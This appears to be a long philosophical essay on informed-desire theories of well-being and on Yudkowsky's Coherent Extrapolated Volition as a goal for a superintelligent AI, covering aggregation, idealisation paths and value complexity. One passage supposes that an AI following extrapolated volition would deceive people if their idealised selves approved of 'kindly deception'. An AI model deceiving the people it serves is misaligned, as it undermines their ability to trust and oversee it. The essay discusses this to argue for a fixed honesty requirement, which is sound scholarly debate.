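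Heathwood's requirement that a desire must last until its object comes about seems a better answer. On this view, the good consists in wanting something while you have it, and the sister's old preference can't contribute to that. But the requirement also makes it easier to defend the green light. If wants stop counting when they disappear, Y scores 30 and X scores 10. If they go on counting in full, Y scores 30 − 30 = 0 and X wins, but then Tom has to keep the house. Even with old wants counted in full, Y would beat X again if the new wishes had a strength of 20 each, because it would score 60 − 30 = 30.

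### Which wants should judge the change?

*The Desire Machine* presents the problem as a counterpart to Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a world that matches your desires. The desire machine instead changes your desires to match the real world. You come out wanting everything that happens, so you have no motive to change anything.

If we judge a change in your desires by the desires you had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake. A child who wants to be an astronaut would have good reason to resist growing out of it. If we judge by the desires you have afterwards, the easiest ones to satisfy have an advantage. Wanting to do woodworking is then better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting whatever already happens is best.

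Perhaps a change is reasonable only if the new desires are a coherent development of the old ones. This would rule out the machine, but an adult's desires are hardly a coherent development of those she had at five. Someone with no desires is also coherent. And even if coherence gave you a reason not to enter the machine, a desire theorist would still have to say that you would be better off inside it.

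*The Desire Machine* instead proposes that desires, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and desire is fitting when its object is desirable. Welfare is then the sum of satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. If wanting to see the green light had a fittingness of 0.1 and the original wants had a fittingness of 1, Y would score 3 and X would score 20.

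This gives the answer most people want, but the theory is no longer purely subjective. The standard can vary between creatures, since it is fitting for a dog, but not its owner, to want dog food. Somebody still has to specify the standard, and for Ana, Bo and Chandra they would have to explain why a symphony, a theorem or a child's happiness is more worth wanting than the sight of a lamp. The rule would then include much of the content that the short version had left to people.

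## Extrapolated volition as a rule that takes its content from people

If a theory weights desires by how fitting they are, somebody has to decide which things are worth wanting. Another option is to let people decide, based on what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should get its goals from humanity in this way. He was asking what programmers should tell the AI to do if they don't trust their own opinions about what is good.

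He begins with a man called Fred and two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. You can't read a volition off a display on the back of someone's neck, so somebody has to define a procedure that takes facts about Fred and the boxes and returns what Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls the procedure a dynamic. (He adds that the name guarantees nothing. You could give it to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of the leaves.)

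### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's definition has eight short clauses. The first four describe imaginary changes to people.

*Knew more* covers Fred's diamond, and would also cover Bo's drink from the polluted river. *Thought faster* includes thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see and prefer a much simpler way.

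*Were more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that people would like to be rid of. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can examine Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This clause goes further than the first two, because learning more about Steve might never have changed Fred's mind.

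The definition includes the phrase *had grown up farther together* because people form their values in company. The AI therefore has to model how people would influence one another, instead of working out what each person would conclude alone. It could leave out influences that they wouldn't want to count.

Under the next two clauses, the AI should act where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable a volition is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Where the spread is large, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide. Where wishes conflict, their strength and clarity matter as well as their number, so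 a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

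The last two clauses let people correct the procedure. Before counting one of Fred's desires, the AI checks whether Fred would want it to count. It also checks whether people would want a different procedure altogether. This is why Yudkowsky calls his proposal an *initial* dynamic. Its output could be a constitution, another kind of AI, or an instruction to shut down.

### What Yudkowsky has revised

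In the document proposing coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky called his essay obsolete because he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs belonged to the description, because if they governed the starting procedure, people might never agree strongly enough to replace it with something better. He kept the proposal as a starting procedure, though he said he might scrap it in 2005. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is therefore misleading when it says he considered the proposal itself obsolete almost immediately after he published it.

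Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the proposal but differs from the original in several ways. Its summary lists only three changes to people: they know everything the AI knows, they can consider all the arguments as fast as the AI can, and they understand and control themselves better. The list no longer includes growing up together. The article also warns against trying extrapolated volition with the first advanced AI. It recommends giving that AI a limited task instead, and suggests that people could agree in advance to try extrapolated volition next.

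The later article also includes more safeguards. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that programmers who adjusted the procedure to make it "come out right" might as well abandon it, although he accepted that someone might inspect the result and switch the machine off. Arbital describes a check by the people who contributed to the project and a fallback procedure in case they reject the result.

### Specifying a procedure instead of a goal

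The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of approach indirect normativity and discusses it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. An indirect instruction gives the AI a way to find its goal, rather than a goal such as "maximise happiness". *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group guide to the book, describes this as outsourcing the problem of specifying what an AI should do.

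"Do what is right" is indirect too, but it is too vague for a programmer to implement. A commenter on a LessWrong post about extrapolated volition compares it to telling a chess program to make good moves. The programmer needs something more definite, such as a test for whether a position is a win, so that the program can work backwards from winning positions. No computer can search every possible game, but with such a test the programmer knows what to approximate. The commenter hopes to define a person's volition in a similar way. The AI would build a model of how she makes decisions, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model for longer.

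People who disagree about an answer may also accept the same procedure for finding it. Arbital imagines two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with a compromise between the two. But both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence by rules they shared, since each expects those rules to prove him right.

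### A short rule and a long answer

Extrapolated volition resembles the informed-desire theories closely enough for a direct comparison:

| | Informed-desire theory | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To say what is good for a person | To give a superintelligent AI its goal |
| Whose desires | Those of the person whose good is in question | Those of everyone now alive |
| Idealisation | She knows and appreciates the relevant facts and reasons well | People also have more time to think, control themselves better, and are closer to who they wish to be |
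| How to combine them | Not needed for one person; Harsanyi averages across people | Look for wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose |
| What happens to the result | It counts as her good | The AI acts on it, and may replace the procedure |

Neither rule includes friendship, knowledge or any other item on Frankena's list. Any that appear in the result are there because of facts about the people whose desires the rule takes as input.

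Yudkowsky left specific values out of the rule because he thought that people have hundreds of psychological drives, and that anyone who wrote ten commandments for an AI would lose everything the commandments didn't cover. He pictured human values as a sum of components, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *U*₃ + …. If there were 245 components and programmers copied only ten, the AI would disregard the other 235. It might, for example, keep us from harm at the cost of our liberty. His alternative was to have the AI find the components in human minds. He wrote that the people now alive "carry the seed complexity" of the future.

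He can therefore hold that value is complex and still state the target in a paragraph. The earlier bound on description length also applies to a program that first extrapolates people's preferences, provided its input includes facts about the rest of the world, such as where the diamond is. Because the program starts from the people who exist now, its output resembles V, the ranking by present preferences, more than W. The complexity thesis can thus still be true of that output.

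The paragraph is short for a human reader, but the program may not be. Arbital says that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests that the AI would first have to learn to follow instructions as people mean them, and then receive this one. Yudkowsky also assumed in 2004 that programmers would teach the procedure to an intelligent machine, because he thought writing it as an ordinary program was hopeless.

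### A target for an AI, and a theory of right

Yudkowsky did not offer his proposal as an account of what is good. He wrote that its output would have "no moral authority", and that other people getting what they want was one of many things he valued. He would refuse to help with some wishes even if everyone shared them.

This changes which objections matter. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 points out that a theory of what is good for someone has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a procedure for an AI only has to identify what people value accurately enough for things to go well. A wrong answer about the man who counts blades of grass would refute a theory of welfare, but might do little harm in practice if an AI's procedure produced it.

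Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a separate moral theory of Yudkowsky's, built on the same idea. On this theory, to ask what is right is to ask what your own way of making decisions would lead to if you knew more, considered more arguments and understood yourself better. The answer depends on your mind as it actually is. A pill that made you want to murder children would not make murder right, just as a pill that made you see seven apples on a table would not add one to the six already there. Rabinowicz made the same point with the metre-long umbrella. Arbital names Harsanyi's and Railton's theories among the closest predecessors. Someone could reject this theory of right and still think that the proposal for an AI was the fairest one available.

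### Agreement instead of the largest sum

Suppose Ana and Bo each want a road across the wetland, with strength 3, and Chandra wants the wetland left alone, with strength 5. Building the road gives a total of 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, and not building it gives −1, so a preference utilitarian builds it. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's 2004 rules would probably not, because Chandra strongly objects and it takes more agreement to make a specific change than to prevent one. (Doing nothing isn't neutral, of course. It gives Chandra what she wants and frustrates the other two.)

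Yudkowsky also guessed that people would want the AI to settle for a good enough result, giving humanity emergency help and leaving people to do the rest for themselves. A preference utilitarian would have no such reason to stop if they could satisfy a few more wishes.

Looking for agreement can also reduce how much of people's variety enters the AI's goal. The six original wants of Ana, Bo and Chandra have nothing in common, and each belongs to only one person, but a preference utilitarian's ranking has to describe them all. The three might agree only that nobody should poison them and that each should be free to pursue their own projects. An AI that acted on this agreement would need no definition of a symphony or a theorem. Its goal would have a shorter description than V, and the variety would be in what the three people did with their freedom. In a similar example from Arbital, people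 agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and leave the toppings alone.

### Starting from particular people

The proposal also blocks the easy way to satisfy people's preferences, which is to change them. The AI judges results by what the people who exist when it starts would want on reflection, so making everyone want a green light would not help it. If those original people would be appalled by the change, that counts against it.

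The protection is weaker if the AI consults people again later. Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to change as people made new decisions, and by then the AI would have influenced them. He was still working out the order of evaluation, since a volition's results help shape the future it takes into account. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that if people's preferences depend on what a system does, satisfying the preferences they reveal shapes people instead of serving them. Extrapolating from an earlier starting point reduces this problem, but each new consultation reintroduces some of it.

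The AI's goal is then closer to the object reading of the desire theory than to the satisfaction reading. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010), a later paper with the same main title, describes a system that discovers what goals we would want on reflection. If people would want the wetland to survive, the AI's goal is the wetland's survival, whether or not anyone goes on wanting it. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky described the volition as the function that makes the AI's decisions, including decisions about its own code, rather than something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy. This resembles Rabinowicz's participant, who takes on other people's preferences, though the AI takes on improved versions of them and acts only where they agree.

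### Whose volition?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define a unique, static target. It treats choosing a target, finding out what people want, and dealing with changes in the target over time as separate problems. Yudkowsky's proposal leaves much of the second and third to the AI, but the programmers still have to solve part of the first, beginning with whose volition to extrapolate.

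The Arbital article proposes extrapolating the volitions of everyone now alive, partly because extrapolated humanity could later choose to give animals or the dead a say, whereas including them at the start might make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also turn out to have wishes that we would regret having counted. But the article admits that both arguments equally support extrapolating only the programmers, who could decide to include everyone else. Its main answer is that living people can object and withdraw their support, and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary they might all agree on. Babies and uncontacted tribes can't object, but the article includes them because ignoring powerless people seems unfair and might offend their relatives.

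A commenter on the article disputes that this boundary is so obvious. You could weight people by their current influence, or include everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or every creature whose wishes can be extrapolated. If the purpose is to avoid conflict, giving everybody equal weight may be a poor choice, because it takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators who have most of it now.

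Specifying one of these five groups takes at most three bits, yet each might give the AI a very different goal. We therefore can't judge from the rule's length how much depends on the choices in it. Yudkowsky noticed something similar about repeated attempts. He would allow programmers who disliked the first result up to three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. That small amount of information could decide which future people get.

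### Which path?

The AI also has to choose an order in which to improve people. Suppose Ana first learns what her friends really think of her symphony. She might give up composing, and she would then do all her later reflection as someone who had quit. If she first had ten more years of practice, she might take the same criticism as useful advice.

Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. You can't ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser without already having a definition of "wiser". You can avoid this circle by asking how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then asking that wiser version of yourself the same question. But a different first step could lead to a different destination. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable destinations, and didn't much mind which one people reached as long as it was a good place to live.

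crazy88 and a co-author apply the philosopher David Sobel's objections to ideal advisers here. A person's opinions change over time, so there may be many idealised versions of her who disagree. Perhaps she can judge some lives only by living them, but living one may leave her unable to judge another fairly. Sobel considers letting her live each life in turn, forget it, and finally remember them all. But she might be unable to judge them fairly from her new point of view, or the process might drive her mad. She might also look at her ordinary self as we would look at ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

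The post suggests a kind of parliament in which many versions of the person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, vote and trade, so that no single version has to remember every life. But somebody still has to choose the members, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. The post concedes that this model doesn't clearly answer the last of Sobel's objections.

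The commenter who used the chess example also points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving him any. So "knew more" can't simply mean having had every experience and adopting whatever desires result. Someone has to separate what an experience teaches a person from the ways it changes her desires without teaching her anything, and the short clause offers no way to do this.

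### How much agreement?

Any method of combining people's wishes has to deal with circular majorities. Suppose Ana, Bo and Chandra are choosing what to do with a field. Ana prefers a wood, then an orchard, then a pond. Bo prefers the orchard, then the pond, then the wood, and Chandra prefers the pond, then the wood, then the orchard. Two of the three prefer the wood to the orchard, two prefer the orchard to the pond, and two prefer the pond to the wood, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions together. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) infers that no definition of society's best interest can be coherent, fair and non-dictatorial.

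Arrow's theorem is less damaging here than it sounds, because it applies to methods that use only the order of people's preferences and must always return a complete ranking. Yudkowsky's procedure also considers how strong the preferences are, and it can decline to act when people disagree too much. But using strengths requires comparing them between people, and declining to act requires a threshold for how much disagreement is too much.

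Another method is Bostrom's parliamentary model, which he devised for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Delegates bargain, and each can use most of her influence on the issues she cares about most. Arbital suggests that a minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them this way without taking control of the AI.

Bargaining also needs a fallback for when the delegates can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate then decides everything. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would all choose heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without an agreement, an ordinary person's prospects are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Getting nothing is worth 0, so she would do better to surrender everything to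 the 1% in return for their not creating hell. Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can't reliably see this problem, perhaps including himself, isn't smart enough to implement his proposal.

A cruel majority would be a problem even with a better fallback. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of extrapolated humanity wants a world where people may create and own artificial minds and hurt them. It proposes letting extrapolated versions of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it makes the rule longer and gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

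*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* objects that any objective function favours some values over others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. An AI could avoid some of this by not interfering in matters like pizza toppings, but it would still have to decide whether abortion or eating meat was more like pizza toppings or more like turning people into paperclips. People who disagree about abortion or eating meat often disagree about how to classify them too.

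*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the assumption that humanity has a hidden common goal for an AI to discover. It describes a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and find that they share one extrapolated volition. If this is the story in Yudkowsky's 2004 document, the summary overstates their agreement. His terrorists and atheist programmer agree on a procedure, which the terrorists accept because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam. The criticism does apply to the procedure's outcome, since the AI has little to do unless people's extrapolated wishes overlap. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats extrapolated volition as a forerunner but doesn't rely on this overlap. Its own target is a "messier collection of actors" with many goals, and it doesn't assume that human flourishing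 has a coherent endpoint.

### Adding fixed principles

In 2004, a reader told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable with a procedure that could let a majority override an individual's rights. Yudkowsky expected humanity to choose a bill of rights for itself, but he refused to write one into the starting procedure. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

*Position* recommends the opposite. It agrees that the standard should be an ideal one rather than what people now choose, but objects that Yudkowsky's is "volitional all the way down". It would have AI systems meet a fixed minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for different values above that. Requiring accuracy and competence adds little in principle, because an AI needs both to work out what people would want if they knew more. Requiring honesty does make a difference, because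 if idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, Yudkowsky's AI would deceive people and an AI with the fixed minimum would not.

*Position* defends the minimum as a set of means that help with almost any goal. This is convincing for accuracy, but a ban on deception that holds even when everyone would want to be deceived is more than a means to what they want, because it adds a particular value to the rule. The ban is still defensible on practical grounds, since people can already test whether an AI is honest but can't yet test whether it has extrapolated humanity's volition correctly.

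## Would the variety survive reflection?

A ban on deception would put one fixed value into the rule. The other values in an AI's goal would still come from extrapolated volition. They would be varied only if people would still want varied things after they had learned and thought much more. The same is true of an informed-desire theory. Ana, Bo and Chandra want six unrelated things now, but perhaps with enough information they would want only one thing.

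### How one criterion produced many wants

The main argument for lasting variety starts from the history of human motives, which Yudkowsky describes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes only according to how many copies of themselves they leave. In principle, an animal could want nothing except to leave copies of its genes. It wouldn't need hunger, because it would know that starving animals have no young. It wouldn't need curiosity either, as long as it knew that investigating things tends to be useful. It would also see no point in having sex with contraception.

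Humans turned out differently because brains that learned from rewards existed for millions of years before brains that could plan. An animal in autumn can't foresee that eating fat now will help it survive the winter and breed in spring. But if its genes make fat rewarding, it only has to learn where to get some. Animals evolved separate rewards for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and much else. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. This was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the goal of reproduction.

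So a one-sentence criterion left people with many wants. Yudkowsky points out that people also evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge, and that a life devoted to copying genes is unattractive by those tastes, though he doesn't try to prove that all their wants would survive reflection. Someone who reflects on her wants has to start from the standards she already has. If those are varied too, she has no obvious reason to merge her wants into a single goal.

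Yudkowsky gives an example in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with something even more enjoyable. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He argues that we can value something both for itself and for the happiness it brings, so showing that happiness plays a part in every decision wouldn't show that it is all we care about. For him, the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it. (He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room that nobody ever saw.)

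This is good evidence about what Yudkowsky wants after some thought, but weaker evidence about people in general. Stock had thought about the same pills and was surprised that anyone would refuse them.

Learning more can also give people new wants. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes Dave, an unhappy loner who has never thought of getting a cat but would want one if he knew what good companions cats are. Other people would want to go to the opera if they had heard some or been taught how to listen to it. If information usually has this effect, informed wants would be more varied than present ones.

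### Urges that people might not endorse

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, a critic accepted his account of where our motives came from but denied that it shows that our values are complex. Suppose a person's real values are the ones she would hold in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her principles and particular judgements fit together and she sees no reason to revise either. Much of what she pursues now might then be mere behaviour, which she would give up after enough thought. An evolutionary explanation of her urges doesn't explain why she would endorse them. The critic concluded only that a person who strongly feels that her own values are simple could be right, not that everyone's values are simple.

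A defender of complexity asked whether the critic would really discard boredom, sympathy for other people, or the wish not to have an outside agent arrange too much of one's life. Yudkowsky had suggested that beings without boredom might spend eternity repeating one excellent experience. The critic thought he might well discard boredom. He sometimes wished he didn't get bored, and he saw no clear reason to turn the emotion into a preference. Endless repetition seemed bad to him because he disliked things that are too easy, but he suspected that this dislike came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge, which didn't seem worth basing his values on. The longer he thought about sympathy, the less clear it was to him why he should keep that either.

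He then argued that "keep" and "discard" were the wrong words, because people begin with intuitions and have to construct preferences from them. On this view, they need a reason to include each preference, not just the lack of a reason to remove it.

This requirement seems too strong. If Chandra has to justify every want by something else, she will eventually reach one she can't justify, which could as easily be pleasure as sympathy, and then none of her wants would pass the test. If she exempts pleasure because its appeal is obvious, a friend can exempt friendship on the same grounds. The critic is still right on the more limited point that some urges clearly don't belong among a person's values. His examples were the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome and how easily some people become addicted to gambling.

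Another participant argued that complexity should be the default assumption, because very few possible sets of values are simple and brains contain a huge amount of accidental detail. Expecting all this detail to reduce to a simple goal would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid. The critic replied that the participant had counted all the detail in a brain, when only the detail relevant to what we would endorse matters. Someone else added that simplicity isn't rare everywhere, since much of mathematics is simple.

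A better reply was that some wants give a person a reason to keep them. Someone who wants varied experiences, or wants her family to be safe, has a reason to avoid becoming a person who no longer cares about these things. The objection was that a belief can also give its holder a reason to keep it, and this doesn't show that the belief is true. The comparison supports the objection only if values can be false in the way that beliefs can. If they can't, it is hard to see what mistake a reflective person makes by continuing to love her children.

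The participants didn't settle the matter. The critic finally suggested that defenders of complexity should retreat to the weaker claim that people who think their values are simple are wrong only in the sense that their plans would be bad by the defenders' own values. He still thought the right values might be simple enough for a programmer to write down in a few decades. Someone replied that even if they are, we don't know what they are, so what we could give an AI today would still be complicated.

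### If everyone wanted only pleasure

In the most extreme version of the critic's suggestion, everyone who was fully informed would want only pleasure. A desire theorist and a hedonist would then appear to recommend the same things.

They would agree completely only on two further conditions. First, each person must want only her own pleasure. If a fully informed Bo wanted his children to enjoy themselves, the desire theory would count their enjoyment as good for him, whereas a hedonist would count it as good only for them. Second, the strength of each desire must match the amount of pleasure. Suppose Ana can have 10 units of pleasure this year or 12 next year, and even when fully informed she cares half as much about next year. The desire theorist would score the options 10 and 6, and the hedonist would score them 10 and 12. (Someone who thought it irrational to care less about the future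 could correct this by changing the definition of "informed".)

If both conditions hold, the two theories rank every life in the same order. The desire theory's content also becomes much shorter to describe. In the earlier example, defining the six wants took 60,000 bits. If pleasure takes 10,000 bits to define, a program could rank outcomes for Ana, Bo and Chandra with that definition and a short instruction to add up the pleasure. Adding more people, even eight billion, would not make the program longer. The complexity thesis would then be true of what people want now but not of what they would want on reflection.

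The theories would still disagree about whether pleasure is good because of how it feels or because informed people want it. If one more fact would lead Chandra to care about the wetland again, the desire theorist would have to count the wetland's survival as good for her. A hedonist could ignore the change, and an AI with a hedonist's goal would never have to ask people what they wanted.

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, describes a person who is repelled and frightened by the idea of getting intense pleasure from opiates or electrical stimulation of her brain. Raibley uses this example to object to hedonism, which implies that such pleasures would be good for her whatever she thinks of them. In the limiting case, the informed-desire theory has the same implication, because she would want the pleasures if she were fully informed. A theorist who counts actual desires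 can give weight to her horror.

### Judging every life from one standpoint

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what a fully informed person would want. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that basing well-being on such preferences is unworkable. One of his reasons is that judging a life may require living it, and living one life can bias your judgment of others.

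The orphan who grew up in a monastery illustrates the difficulty. To compare his options, his informed self needs to know what it is like to be a gardener and what it is like to be a monk who has known no other life. Nobody who remembers twenty years of gardening can have the second experience. Amnesia between lives would make it possible, but once his memories returned, he would recall the monastery from a point of view that no such monk has.

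One reply is that Sobel asks for too much accuracy. We can tell that a day with a good book goes better than a day under attack by baboons without living through both. Easy cases like this don't show that every comparison is possible, but a theory of well-being may not need every comparison. A definition of baldness doesn't have to sort every head into bald or not bald, and perhaps some pairs of lives have no ranking either. This reply seems reasonable for a desire theorist, but it is a problem for a preference utilitarian who wants to add up everyone's well-being.

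crazy88 and a co-author explain why it is hard to resolve conflicts between the many informed versions of one person. Choosing the version from one particular moment would be arbitrary. Combining them requires some way to trade one version's preferences against another's, which is the problem of comparing different people's welfare again, but within a single life. And anyone who claims that the versions would all agree needs an argument for it.

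Their parliament of extrapolated selves settles such conflicts without amnesia, but it doesn't address the worry that led Sobel to consider amnesia. As the post acknowledges, no member has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, so members may overrate or underrate parts of their lives. Such errors may matter less in an AI's procedure than in a theory of well-being.

The parliament's rules could also determine how much variety survives. Suppose ten extrapolated versions of Chandra meet. Six want only pleasure, and four want the wetland preserved as well. If they settle each question by majority vote, the six will have the wetland drained as soon as that would bring a little more pleasure. If they can trade votes, the four may give up their votes on everything else to save it.

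The parliament deals least well with Sobel's last objection, that an informed self might think her ordinary self better off dead because an ordinary life falls so far short of her own. Behavioural economists have found a similar pattern in ordinary people, who typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. Experimenters can exploit this to lead people into circular preferences. An AI would have to convert such reactions into consistent judgements about outcomes before acting on them, and the conversion might remove the bias against ordinary life. This answer is promising, but somebody would have to decide which of the informed self's reactions are biases.

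### Does the informed self speak for the person?

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that even if an informed self could judge every life, the person herself might have no reason to accept the verdict. Noggle builds on her argument, which begins with the reasons for idealising desires at all. If Dave's lack of information makes him mistaken not to want a cat, then people can also be mistaken because they lack the right experience, education or character. A man too impatient to enjoy being a parent might find it immensely rewarding if he became more patient.

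But a theorist can't say which traits are the right ones without already having a view about which lives are good. Noggle says he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or might leave philosophy for an MBA if he became more worldly. To avoid taking sides, the ideal self would have to consider every option from the point of view of every person the original could become, and would then hardly resemble the original. Noggle quotes a philosopher who imagines replying "So what?" on hearing what such a being wants.

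A defender can say that the ideal self is just a vivid way to describe corrected desires. Noggle answers that this changes nothing, because the desires would still belong to imaginary people with other characters and educations. He traces the mistake to a comparison with knowledge. Ideal conditions for forming beliefs can leave out everything particular to the believer, since the same things are true for everyone. A theory of well-being can't leave out so much, because what makes one person well off may not do the same for another. Noggle proposes separating the central concerns that make someone the person she is from her more peripheral ones.

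Rosati complains that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals can count among her motives. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) discusses Railton's version, in which your informed self advises your actual self. He argues that your informed self can't want you to have a desire that it would be irrational for you to have, so you must be able to acquire the desire rationally. Her advice is therefore limited by what she could reliably convey to you.

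These replies make idealisation less likely to eliminate variety. If the informed Chandra must keep Chandra's ideals and central concerns, and can recommend only desires that Chandra could rationally acquire, she is less likely to end up wanting only pleasure. A theorist who lets the informed self change without limit can reach simpler values more easily, but Chandra then has more reason to ask why that self's desires should determine what is good for her.

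### The order in which people learn

crazy88 and a co-author distinguish idealising a person from extrapolating her. An idealised Chandra simply has certain features, such as unlimited speed of thought. An extrapolated Chandra is what the actual one would become through particular changes, and she need not be ideal in any way. Extrapolation therefore requires a path, and, as with Ana and the criticism of her symphony, the order of the steps can change the result.

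Suppose Chandra is going to attend a philosophy seminar and spend a year in a hut beside the wetland. At the seminar, she will hear a persuasive argument that we should give up any want we can't justify. If the seminar comes first, she can't justify caring about the wetland, so she gives that up and spends the year in the hut thinking about her theorem. If the year comes first, she grows so attached to the wetland that she later rejects the argument because it would require her to stop caring about the place. She has the same two experiences either way, but she keeps one of her original wants in the first case and both in the second. At 10,000 bits for each want, the content is 10,000 bits long in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

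This problem came up in the discussion of boredom. The defender of complexity realised that if reflection includes changing yourself, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against losing values, while the critic would begin by weakening his own. The defender therefore doubted that reflective equilibrium was any use for designing an AI. The critic agreed that they could end up with very different values, and thought this could happen through thinking alone if people began with different intuitions about how to think. He took this to support his side, because it meant nobody had shown that the values we would hold after reflection are complex.

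It is therefore misleading to talk about *the* content of an informed-desire theory or of extrapolated volition until somebody specifies a path. Even ten lessons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and picking one adds about 22 bits to the rule. A theorist could instead count only the wants that survive on every path, which would exclude the wetland. This makes the result more secure but favours short lists, because a want is removed if it disappears on any one path. A theorist could also say that it is indeterminate whether the wetland's survival is good for Chandra.

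It might be better to let the actual Chandra choose the path. She cares about the wetland now, so she would probably want to spend the year there first. The rule would stay short, because her choice would be one more fact about people used as an input. But her present wants would then strongly influence which informed wants count, and the point of idealising was that present wants can be badly mistaken.

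### Agreement and simplicity

Defenders of extrapolated volition often hope that people's wishes would converge. That is a different matter from whether they would become simpler:

| | Each person wants one thing | Each person wants many things |
|---|---|---|
| People want the same things | Everyone wants only pleasure | Everyone wants everything on Frankena's list |
| People want different things | One wants tulips, another wants silence, and so on | Ana, Bo and Chandra as they are now |

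If everyone came to share the same fifty wants, and each want took 10,000 bits to define, the content would need only 500,000 bits. But if eight billion people each came to have a single want, and these wants had nothing in common, the content would need 80 trillion bits, or 10 terabytes. So even if the critic is right that each person's values would become simple, the ranking that adds them together could still be very complex.

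This distinction matters when interpreting evidence from real discussions. If a group spent a weekend discussing a plan to save a wetland and everyone ended up in favour, that would be some evidence of convergence on policy. It wouldn't show that their values had become simpler, because one person might want to protect the birds, another to prevent floods and a third to spite the developers. A weekend is also much shorter than the hypothetical period of reflection in extrapolated volition.

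People who have spent their careers thinking about well-being provide a longer, though uncontrolled, test. They still disagree about whether pleasure is the only good, and the utilitarians among them disagree about what to add up and how. This is some evidence against easy convergence, but the disagreement is about theories, and two philosophers can defend opposite theories while wanting much the same things for themselves and their children. Researchers could test convergence more directly by asking people to list what they want for its own sake, giving them information and time, and then asking again, with different groups receiving the same information in different orders. Comparing the lists would show whether they had become shorter and whether they had become more alike.
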